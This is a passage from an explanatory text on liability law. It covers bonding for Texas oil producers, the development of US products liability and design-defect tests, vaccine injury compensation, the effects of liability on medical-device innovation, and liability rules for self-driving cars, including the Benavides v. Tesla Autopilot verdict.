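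In the published version of the study, Alberini and Austin (2002) again found fewer and less severe releases under strict liability, and more releases where there were more small firms. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, which fits poorly with Ringleb and Wiggins's claim that liability created many new small companies. Existing small firms may have taken on riskier work instead.

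### Bonds for Texas oil producers

If small companies cause more harm because they cannot pay for it, making them able to pay should reduce the harm. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) tested this in Texas. Oil and gas producers there must plug the wells they have finished using, because unplugged wells can contaminate groundwater. But a producer that goes bankrupt can leave its wells unplugged, as "orphans" for the state to deal with.

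In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the producer does not meet its obligations. The requirement took effect for each producer when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule began to apply to them. This let Boomhower compare producers that had to hold a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one.

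Many of these companies were tiny. In the years before the change, 40% of the 8,235 active producers had annual revenue below about $86,000. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of producers that left the industry each year, counting years from March to February.

| Producers by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
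| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The bond requirement had almost no effect on the largest producers, which could already pay for their wells. Output at the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%, and larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

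The environmental improvements were large. The number of wells orphaned each month by companies leaving the industry fell from about sixteen to about three. Orphan wells per lease operated by these companies fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% per lease. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers accounted for this improvement, while large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

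Boomhower checked whether something else could have caused these changes. The other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the effect on departures stayed about the same, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. The blowout result is the least certain because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies. The study provides much stronger evidence of causation than the other two, but it does not compare strict liability with negligence, because producers already had to plug their wells and the new law changed whether they could escape the cost.

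### How bonds change behaviour

The bonds were small compared with the clean-up costs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Texas legislators that the bond for a single well was $2 per foot of depth. A 1,000-foot well therefore needed a $2,000 bond, while plugging a well cost $23,000 on average. A producer could instead post $25,000 to cover up to ten wells.

Such small sums probably had a large effect partly because the companies selling bonds screened producers. They based their prices on a producer's finances and safety record, and some producers with the worst records left the industry. A bond therefore works partly like a licence, except that the company judging the applicant loses money if it judges badly. The Texas results also combine two effects, since some producers became more careful and others left.

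Some of the producers that left may have been doing more good than harm. In 2003 supporters of a bill to relax the rules told the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for the Texas House, that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price. They blamed this partly on the insurance market after the attacks of September 2001. If they were right, some safe producers may have closed because bonds were scarce. Boomhower found that the production lost altogether was already expensive, and its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits. That makes the loss less worrying, but he did not show this for each well.

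Recent research confirms that liability works poorly when companies can't pay, and suggests that bonding has not solved the problem. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) uses twenty years of data on most onshore gas wells and coal mines in the United States. It describes companies that keep nearly worthless wells and mines running to put off the clean-up, and rich companies that sell their dirtiest sites to buyers who cannot afford to restore them. Regulators then hesitate to enforce the rules, because a large bill could bankrupt the new owner and leave the state with the site. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* reports that unrecorded orphan wells still poison groundwater in Texas.

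Larger bonds would reduce this problem but would exclude more small companies. They suit fairly predictable costs, such as plugging a well, because an insurer can estimate them and the bond can cover them in full. They are much less useful for a disaster like Deepwater Horizon. The $150 million that regulators can demand from an offshore operator is less than 2% of what BP paid for damage to natural resources alone, and insurers may offer little cover for a rare catastrophe, as the early nuclear insurance pools showed.

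Lawmakers can also hold companies liable after they sell a dangerous site. Under the Oil Pollution Act, an owner that knows about a leak and sells the site without telling the buyer remains liable. This rule does not help when the buyer knows about the danger but is too poor to deal with it. If sellers also remained liable for clean-up costs that buyers failed to pay, they would have a reason to check a buyer's finances before selling.

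## Consumer products and vaccines

Strict liability worked poorly against oil producers and waste handlers that could not pay damages, but most manufacturers of cars, drinks and medicines could. American courts held these manufacturers responsible for more and more injuries during the twentieth century, and in the 1960s the courts adopted strict liability for defective products. By the end of the century, many courts had returned to asking whether a product's design was reasonable, and Congress had moved most vaccine claims out of the ordinary courts.

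### The wheel, the bottle and the lathe

Before 1916, someone hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue only the business that sold it to them. Courts treated the manufacturer's duty of care as part of its contract with the dealer, so the duty did not extend to the dealer's customers. New York made exceptions for poisons and some other dangerous goods.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care even though they had no contract. The old rule would have limited Buick's duty to the dealer, who Buick knew would resell the car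 and who was almost certain not to use it.

MacPherson still had to prove negligence. The dissenting judge pointed out that the supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels, none of which had previously turned out to be made of bad wood. If no reasonable inspection could have found the flaw, MacPherson would have lost.

Gladys Escola, a Californian waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. A colleague threw away the pieces, and she could not identify any specific carelessness by the bottler. A history of her case, also called *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, records that workers' compensation paid her $42.60 and that a jury then awarded her $2,900. The California Supreme Court upheld the award in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), using the same reasoning that had helped the pedestrian in *Byrne v. Boadle*. Carefully filled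 and inspected bottles do not normally explode, so the jury could infer negligence even though the bottler had shown that it took considerable precautions.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted the court to adopt strict liability openly. Customers cannot refute a manufacturer's evidence about its own factory. He argued that if a jury may find negligence however strong that evidence is, the manufacturer is already close to strictly liable. He also thought manufacturers were best placed to prevent defects and could insure against injuries, spreading the cost among their customers. Retailers were already liable without fault under warranty law, which covers the promises that come with a sale, and could pass the cost to the manufacturer. Letting customers sue the manufacturer directly would avoid the extra lawsuits.

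Traynor's insurance argument would also support liability for injuries from products without defects, because manufacturers could insure people against those injuries too. He limited his rule to defective products in normal use, and his other arguments support that limit better.

Traynor won over his colleagues on the California Supreme Court nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when the wood flew out and hit his forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer objected that sales law required him to report the breach of warranty within a reasonable time, and that he had waited more than ten months. Traynor answered that this rule suited businesses that dealt with each other but was a trap for injured consumers. The court unanimously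 held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it sells a product knowing that nobody will inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone.

Greenman did not need the new rule to win. His experts had testified that the machine's screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident, so the jury could have found negligence from that evidence.

The American Law Institute adopted strict products liability in section 402A of the Restatement (Second), published in 1965. The section makes commercial sellers liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to users, even if they took all possible care and the victim bought nothing from them. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) says the change came because negligence and warranty law had not protected consumers well enough, and because manufacturers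 often held the evidence a negligence claimant needed. Almost every state adopted the section within a few years. In a suit against Ford, the California Supreme Court said that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source", so a carmaker would be liable even for an undetectable flaw in a supplier's wheel.

### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A defined every defect the same way, as a danger greater than an ordinary consumer would expect. This definition worked for an exploding bottle, which a jury could compare with millions of sound ones. It was harder to apply when every unit had the same dangerous feature. In 1998 the Institute's Restatement (Third) divided defects into three kinds. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the three definitions, and the table applies them to a car whose roof collapses in a rollover.

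| Kind of defect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design | One car left the factory with a weld missing |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | Every car of that model has roof pillars that are too thin |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | The manual does not mention that a heavy load on the roof makes a rollover more likely |

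Only manufacturing defects bring strict liability in the full sense. The court compares the car with the manufacturer's own specifications, however good the factory's quality control was. Liability for design and warning defects depends on what was reasonable. A carmaker that chose a reasonable design and gave reasonable warnings is not liable on either ground, even if it knew that some people would still die in rollovers.

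The company that made Coca-Cola's bottles tested about one in every 600 under high pressure. Under strict liability, it could decide for itself whether more testing was worth the cost. But when a plaintiff claims that a product's design is defective, a court has to decide whether a safer design would have been worth the cost.

Claimants must still prove a manufacturing defect. Tiburicio Ledesma said his new Ford truck's rear axle came loose and caused a crash, while Ford said the crash broke the axle loose. A jury awarded him $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether a part departed from Ford's specifications. Texas does not usually accept a malfunction alone as proof of a defect. Elsewhere, products liability includes a malfunction doctrine more generous to claimants, and Ramakrishnan proposes a similar one for negligence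 claims about AI models. These rules apply only to products, and courts disagree about whether software is a product.

### Two tests for a car roof

Courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a car's roof is defective if it protects people less well than a reasonable consumer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The Restatement (Third) requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. According to Clune, its drafters acknowledged that this was a return to Learned Hand's negligence formula.

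If a car's roof has a 1-in-10,000 chance, over the car's lifetime, of crushing someone and doing $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $100 per car. A stronger roof would prevent $60 of that harm. If the stronger roof adds $40 to the cost of a car, the existing roof is defective under the risk-utility test. If it adds $80, the existing roof is not defective, and the people it injures bear the loss. Under the consumer-expectations test they might still win, because a jury could decide that drivers expect a roof to hold in an ordinary rollover.

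The consumer-expectations test does not always favour the victim. Someone who buys a convertible knows it has no solid roof, so he can hardly expect one to protect him. But a cheap roll bar might make the car much safer, so he could have a better case under the risk-utility test.

In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo*, a 2017 rollover case in Nevada's highest court, Ford argued that consumers have no expectations about a roof's strength-to-weight ratio. The court kept the consumer-expectations test anyway. It reasoned that experts could explain the risks and that jurors could then decide whether the roof gave less protection than a reasonable consumer would expect. Jurors could also consider the manufacturer's advertising, instructions and warnings.

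Ford's objection is one of the main reasons other courts abandoned the test. People may have no clear idea how a complicated product should perform in an unusual accident, so a jury's answer is hard to predict. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the new Restatement, defend their rule in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that most American courts already required an alternative design, and that consumer expectations alone cannot work as a test.

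Clune's survey of state law found that seven states use the original consumer-expectations test, while sixteen jurisdictions use the risk-utility test and require claimants to offer an alternative design. Most of the rest combine the two. California, for example, allows the consumer-expectations test only when jurors can apply it without expert help. Claimants in the seven consumer-expectations states almost always offer an alternative design anyway, because it is persuasive evidence, so the tests differ less in practice.

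Clune objects that requiring an alternative design brings back the burden that strict liability was supposed to remove. Claimants have to find and pay for engineers to redesign a product whose maker has most of the relevant information. Nebraska's highest court rejected the requirement in 1987 for a similar reason. The burden is much heavier for a new kind of product with no safer version on the market than for something like a car roof, where a claimant can point to a competitor's stronger one.

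### Vaccines and the suits of the 1980s

A well-made vaccine can injure a few of the people who take it. The drafters of section 402A addressed this in a comment, reproduced in LSU Law's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2002), using the example of the rabies vaccine. The vaccine often had serious side effects, but rabies was always fatal. The drafters concluded that such a product, if properly prepared and sold with proper warnings, "is not defective, nor is it unreasonably dangerous".

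Manufacturers could be held liable for badly made vaccines. In 1955 some batches of Cutter Laboratories' polio vaccine contained live virus and gave children polio. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still held it liable, and Traynor cited the case as a precedent in *Greenman*.

In the 1980s most vaccine suits concerned DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents blamed its whooping-cough component for seizures and brain damage. Families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

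The comment on unavoidably unsafe products should have defeated many of these claims, but courts applied it inconsistently, and families could argue that the warnings were inadequate or that a safer vaccine was possible. Doctors later found that genetic mutations had caused some of the epilepsies that parents had blamed on DTP. Manufacturers were therefore leaving the market partly because of claims they might have won.

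### The no-fault scheme

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Families must apply to a federal compensation scheme before they can sue a manufacturer, and officials called special masters decide their claims. A table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise, the family must prove causation. In either case, the family does not have to prove negligence or a defect.

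The scheme covers medical costs, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It also pays lawyers for reasonable claims that fail. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. Families unhappy with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but the Act restricts what they can argue.

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. The government removed her condition from the table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines shortly before her parents applied for compensation, so they had to prove that the vaccine had caused it, and they could not. They then sued the manufacturer, claiming that the vaccine was badly designed. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act bars claims for "side effects that were unavoidable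 even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Her parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to two. Justice Scalia reasoned that someone can nearly always imagine a different design that would avoid a side effect, so "unavoidable" would mean little if families could base a claim on such a design. He read the Act as taking the vaccine's design as given. Manufacturers can still face suits over badly made doses and inadequate warnings. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that Congress had borrowed the Act's wording from the comment to section 402A, and that the majority had left nobody responsible for making manufacturers improve their designs.

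Her concern about incentives is reasonable. The tax depends on how many diseases a dose prevents, not on how many people it injures, so a company that develops a safer version pays no less tax. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve vaccines, and companies compete for sales, but neither exactly replaces the lost incentive. A tax that fell when a vaccine caused fewer injuries would preserve more of that incentive without exposing manufacturers to unpredictable verdicts.

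By 2025 the scheme had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims. Congress wanted special masters to decide each claim within 240 days, but many take years. People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have had to use a separate federal programme, which has paid very few of them. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the main scheme broken and promised to fix it. The health secretary can change the table of injuries by regulation, but Congress would have to amend the Act to remove the bar on design claims.

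The case for special treatment is stronger for vaccines than for most products because much of their benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Some evidence also suggests that government support encouraged new vaccines. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites Amy Finkelstein's finding that three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. One of these policies was the 1986 Act's protection from lawsuits, but the other two increased demand directly, so the overall figure does not show how much the legal protection contributed.

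### Does liability discourage new products?

Liability makes new products that might injure someone more expensive to sell, but it also makes research that leads to safer products more valuable. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers' spending on liability insurance with their spending on research in the 1980s. They estimated that, at the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to the size of the business by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones.

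This is a correlation between companies, and causation could run the other way. A company that develops many new products may pay more for insurance because insurers know little about those products. But Galasso and Luo found a similar pattern when they studied changes in the law. In 2017 they reported that medical-device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, probably because doctors had less reason to demand safer equipment.

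Their research on implants shows how liability can do the opposite. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product began to break up inside patients. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per suit. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling the material.

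Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain what suppliers did next. Suppose implant makers differ in how much they would pay for a unit of material, with their limits spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price p, a fraction 1 − p of them will buy. If each sale brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l, and the material costs nothing to make, the supplier chooses the price that maximises

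(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2, and sales are (1 − l)/2. As l rises, the material becomes more expensive and fewer companies can afford to develop implants. Once l reaches 1, the supplier cannot profit at any price and leaves the market. It loses little by leaving if most of its customers are in other industries.

DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In a January 1993 letter to customers, which Galasso and Luo reprint, it said it was changing its policy because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

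Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose safety problems had started the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. This makes falling demand for implants a less likely cause. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change noticeably. The published version, Galasso and Luo (2022), also reported a large fall in implant innovation.

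In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. That timing fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

The implant makers' trouble did not come from strict liability as such, because a negligence rule would not have stopped patients from suing DuPont. Vitek's bankruptcy had left patients looking for someone else to pay. DuPont had good defences and won its trials, but the cost of the lawsuits was far out of proportion to its sales. An exemption for suppliers dealt with this problem while leaving implant makers responsible for their own products.

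### Harmful products and useful ones

A fall in new products may be a benefit if the products that were never made would have hurt people. The 36% fall in implant patents was probably a real loss, because it affected devices that had not caused the lawsuits, and both valuable and less valuable patents declined. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of losing these devices to be no less than $4.1 billion a year, but did not subtract the injuries the devices might have caused.

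Lawsuits against the makers of allegedly dangerous medical devices had a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product of the same type. Applications from other companies making that type of device fell by less. Applications for other types did not fall, companies patented as much as before, and new products returned soon after the lawsuits ended.

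Companies may be sued more often when their products are already failing, which could also explain the fall. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for lawsuits that arose for other reasons. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept reports of problems with about 100 types of device in an undisclosed database, and the lack of public information affected how often patients sued. In 2008 a Supreme Court ruling shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Analyses using each of these sources of variation supported the original result.

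Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, with a smaller share of reported problems involving death or injury. Companies also filed more safety-related patents. This suggests that liability improved the products as well as delaying them. But some of the delay may have been harmful. Lawyers often advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because claimants may use the change as evidence that the old version was defective. This can give a company a legal reason to postpone the improvements that liability is supposed to encourage.

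## Cars, with and without drivers

Products liability covers defects such as a weak roof or a crumbling wheel, but most claims over road accidents concern the driver. The United States and Britain make the injured person prove that the driver was careless. Germany has held the person who keeps the car strictly liable since 1909, so the two rules have applied to much the same technology for over a century. Self-driving software is a bigger problem for the American and British rule, because there may be no driver whose care a court can judge.

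### The careless driver and the German keeper

In most American states, a pedestrian hit by a car must show that the driver failed to take reasonable care. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports a Florida case in which a passenger was hurt when a motorcycle tipped over. The trial judge had told jurors they could infer the driver's negligence unless he proved otherwise. The appeals court held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial.

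A negligence claim against a driver with no money is worth little, so Britain and nearly every US state require drivers to carry liability insurance. About a dozen states also have no-fault schemes, in which people's own insurers pay their medical bills and some of their lost earnings, up to a limit, whoever caused the accident. Under these schemes, only people with more serious injuries can sue the other driver.

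Under Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, the keeper of a car must pay if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. Magnus (2019), in *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany*, defines the keeper as the person who benefits from the car and decides who uses it and when, which usually means the owner. The main defence is force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or avoided, so a fault inside the car never qualifies. Courts rarely accept this defence. An avalanche in a region that never has them would qualify, as would a stranger cutting the brake line. A storm that blew a parked trailer into another car did not qualify, partly because the media had warned of it the day before.

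The driver is also liable unless he can show that he was not at fault, a rule close to the instruction that the Florida court rejected. But the Act caps the damages keepers and drivers owe under it at €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property. To recover more, a victim has to prove fault under the ordinary civil code. Victims who were careless themselves receive less.

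For many accidents the two rules give the same result. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, cites a finding that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020. If the victim can prove that the error was the defendant's, the victim can also recover damages under negligence law. The German rule helps victims most when a hidden fault caused the crash or when nobody saw what the driver did.

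It is much harder to say whether the German rule prevents accidents. Magnus reports that 3,275 people died on German roads in 2018, but comparing countries' road deaths would not isolate the rule's effect, because deaths also depend on speed limits, road design, medical care and the distance people drive. Insurance weakens the effect of both strict liability and negligence, because drivers pay premiums instead of damages. In Shavell's theory, strict liability should make people drive less, but for insured drivers it can do so only if premiums rise with distance.

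### When nobody is driving

Suppose a car drives itself through a red light and hits a cyclist while its owner reads in the back seat. The owner has done nothing careless. An engineer may have made a mistake months earlier, but the cyclist could find it only by examining the software and the company's test records. Automation also undermines Peck's argument for leaving familiar activities to negligence, because very few jurors have experience testing driving software.

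Liability problems arise even when a car still has a driver. A 2017 German reform lets drivers turn their attention from the road while an approved system is in control, but they must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them or is obviously malfunctioning. Magnus thinks courts may nevertheless blame a driver if watching the road would have prevented the crash, in which case drivers could be held liable for doing what the reform allows.

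German victims need not wait for courts to resolve this, because the keeper is liable whether a person or a computer was driving. Lawmakers' main change was to raise the caps on liability when an automated system causes the harm, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property. They did so because they had no accident record to rely on, and a car out of control might hurt many people before it stopped. The same caps now apply to fully autonomous cars. The Act normally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour, but not while they are driving autonomously. In 2019 Magnus pointed out that the compulsory insurance minimums were still below the caps, at €7.5 million for injuries and €1.22 million for property.

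Britain needed a bigger change because it had started from negligence. Parliament passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in 2018. Its first part, consolidated in *Automated vehicles* (2022), requires the car's insurer to pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. A vehicle is driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

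If the cyclist suffers £200,000 of harm and was 25% to blame, the insurer pays £150,000. If defective software caused the crash and the manufacturer would have owed the cyclist £150,000, it owes that amount to the insurer instead. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss and will presumably pass it on through premiums. In both cases the cyclist receives the money without investigating the software. The insurer is better placed than the cyclist to sue the manufacturer, because it can afford experts and may see many similar crashes.

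The British rule also protects people inside the car, with some exceptions. Someone who carelessly lets the car start driving itself in unsuitable conditions cannot claim if that carelessness was the sole cause of the accident. A policy can also exclude an insured person's own injuries if he made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update that he should have known was critical for safety. The insurer must still pay an injured outsider then, but it can recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows.

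The table compares what happens when a car with no human driver injures a pedestrian.

| Country | Who pays first | What the pedestrian must prove, besides the injury | When the manufacturer bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper, through insurance | The operation of the car caused it | The keeper's insurer shows that a defect contributed |
| Britain | The car's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer shows that the manufacturer would have been liable to the pedestrian |
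| United States | Usually the manufacturer or the company operating the car | A defect or carelessness that caused the injury | The pedestrian wins |

The German and British systems guarantee compensation better than they discipline manufacturers. A German manufacturer can avoid paying by showing that the car had no defect when it was sold, or that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The keeper's insurer then bears the loss, even though only the manufacturer can improve the software. The British Act covers accidents that an automated vehicle partly causes, but it does not define "cause", so it is unclear whether the Act applies when a car drives perfectly and a cyclist swerves into it.

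British courts have had no chance to decide because the rule applies only to vehicles on an official list, which was still empty in June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, monitoring their safety and investigating incidents. In June 2025 the Department for Transport planned small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation from the second half of 2027.

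### Benavides v. Tesla

The United States has no equivalent national rule, so people hurt by automated cars have to bring their claims under existing tort law. The best-known verdict concerns a car that was only partly automated. Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver had to watch the road constantly, and Tesla instructed drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic.

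On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, while on the phone with an airline. He dropped the phone and bent down to find it. He had also been pressing the accelerator, and the car was going about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. It ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

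McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, their two main claims about the design were that drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it could not handle and that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. A driver who ignored the car's warnings received a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash.

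The claimants also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its publicity encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. In a 2016 advertisement, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reported. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Law360 reported a total award of $329 million, made up of about $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation, or about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides this into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. With the punitive damages, Tesla owed about $243 million. According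 to Fortune (2025), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

If McGee had been the one injured, he might have received nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most states bar a driver who was 67% responsible from recovering damages. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, so Tesla could escape liability for most of these deaths even if juries always found Autopilot defective. This makes its incentive to improve Autopilot much weaker than the $243 million verdict suggests.

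Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would lower Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

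In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other industry groups argue that the claimants found no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. The claimants wanted software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None of these was standard at the time, and the last might have made cars brake for imaginary obstacles and get hit from behind. The groups fear that a company will leave out a useful safety feature if including it leads juries to demand several more.

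The point about false braking is sound, but it does not apply to blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads or to suspending it for longer after a strikeout. Industry custom is also a weak defence, because Hand rejected it for tugboat radios and Tesla had itself told drivers which roads were unsuitable. Tesla has a better argument on causation, since McGee was overriding the car's speed control with his foot and might have reached for his phone even with Autopilot off. One of the claimants' experts testified that a longer suspension would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, but Bloom left the question to the jury.

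The claimants would have had a simpler case in Germany, because McGee's insurer would have had to pay without proof of a defect. But both victims together could have recovered at most €5 million without proving fault, or €10 million if Autopilot had counted as a highly automated system. In Britain, the rule that makes the insurer pay would not have applied, because McGee was supposed to be monitoring the car, so the victims would have sued him for ordinary negligence and almost certainly won.

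### A competent human driver

A court judging driving software could ask whether a competent human driver in the same position would have avoided the crash. Jurors could answer this without understanding the code, and victims would not have to pay engineers to propose a better design. The manufacturer would be responsible for the software's bad driving much as an employer is responsible for a chauffeur's careless driving.

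Britain is considering a similar standard for approving vehicles, though not for deciding who pays after a crash. The Department for Transport's draft principles require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than requiring them to match the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. A proposed United Nations regulation uses almost the same wording. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it.

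Critics quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a companion summary of responses, called comparisons with human drivers unambitious and poorly defined. They said the public expects self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, as it expects of trains and aircraft. Manufacturers replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. The critics' objection is stronger in court than at the approval stage. If a child runs into the road too late for any human to react, but a cheap software change would have let the car stop in time, the human standard would excuse the manufacturer but the Hand formula would not.

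Software may also fail where a person would not. The consultation accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks, especially in traffic shared with human drivers. The fleet as a whole can still be much safer. The consultation cites research by the self-driving taxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. These figures come from one company and may not hold for others.

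Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 equally costly crashes a year, and victims can prove negligence in 80. A self-driving fleet replaces them and causes only 15, but a competent human would have avoided 10 of those. If a court excused the manufacturer because its fleet was safer overall, the company would pay for none of the 15, and liability would give it no reason to fix even the simplest errors. If the court instead compared the fleet's driving in each crash with a competent human's, the company would pay for 10. Under strict liability, it would pay for all 15, still far fewer than the 80 that human drivers would have paid for.

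An overall comparison could also hide a growing danger to one group, such as motorcyclists. Under the draft principles, manufacturers should therefore avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The principles set no numerical target because the first British fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics.

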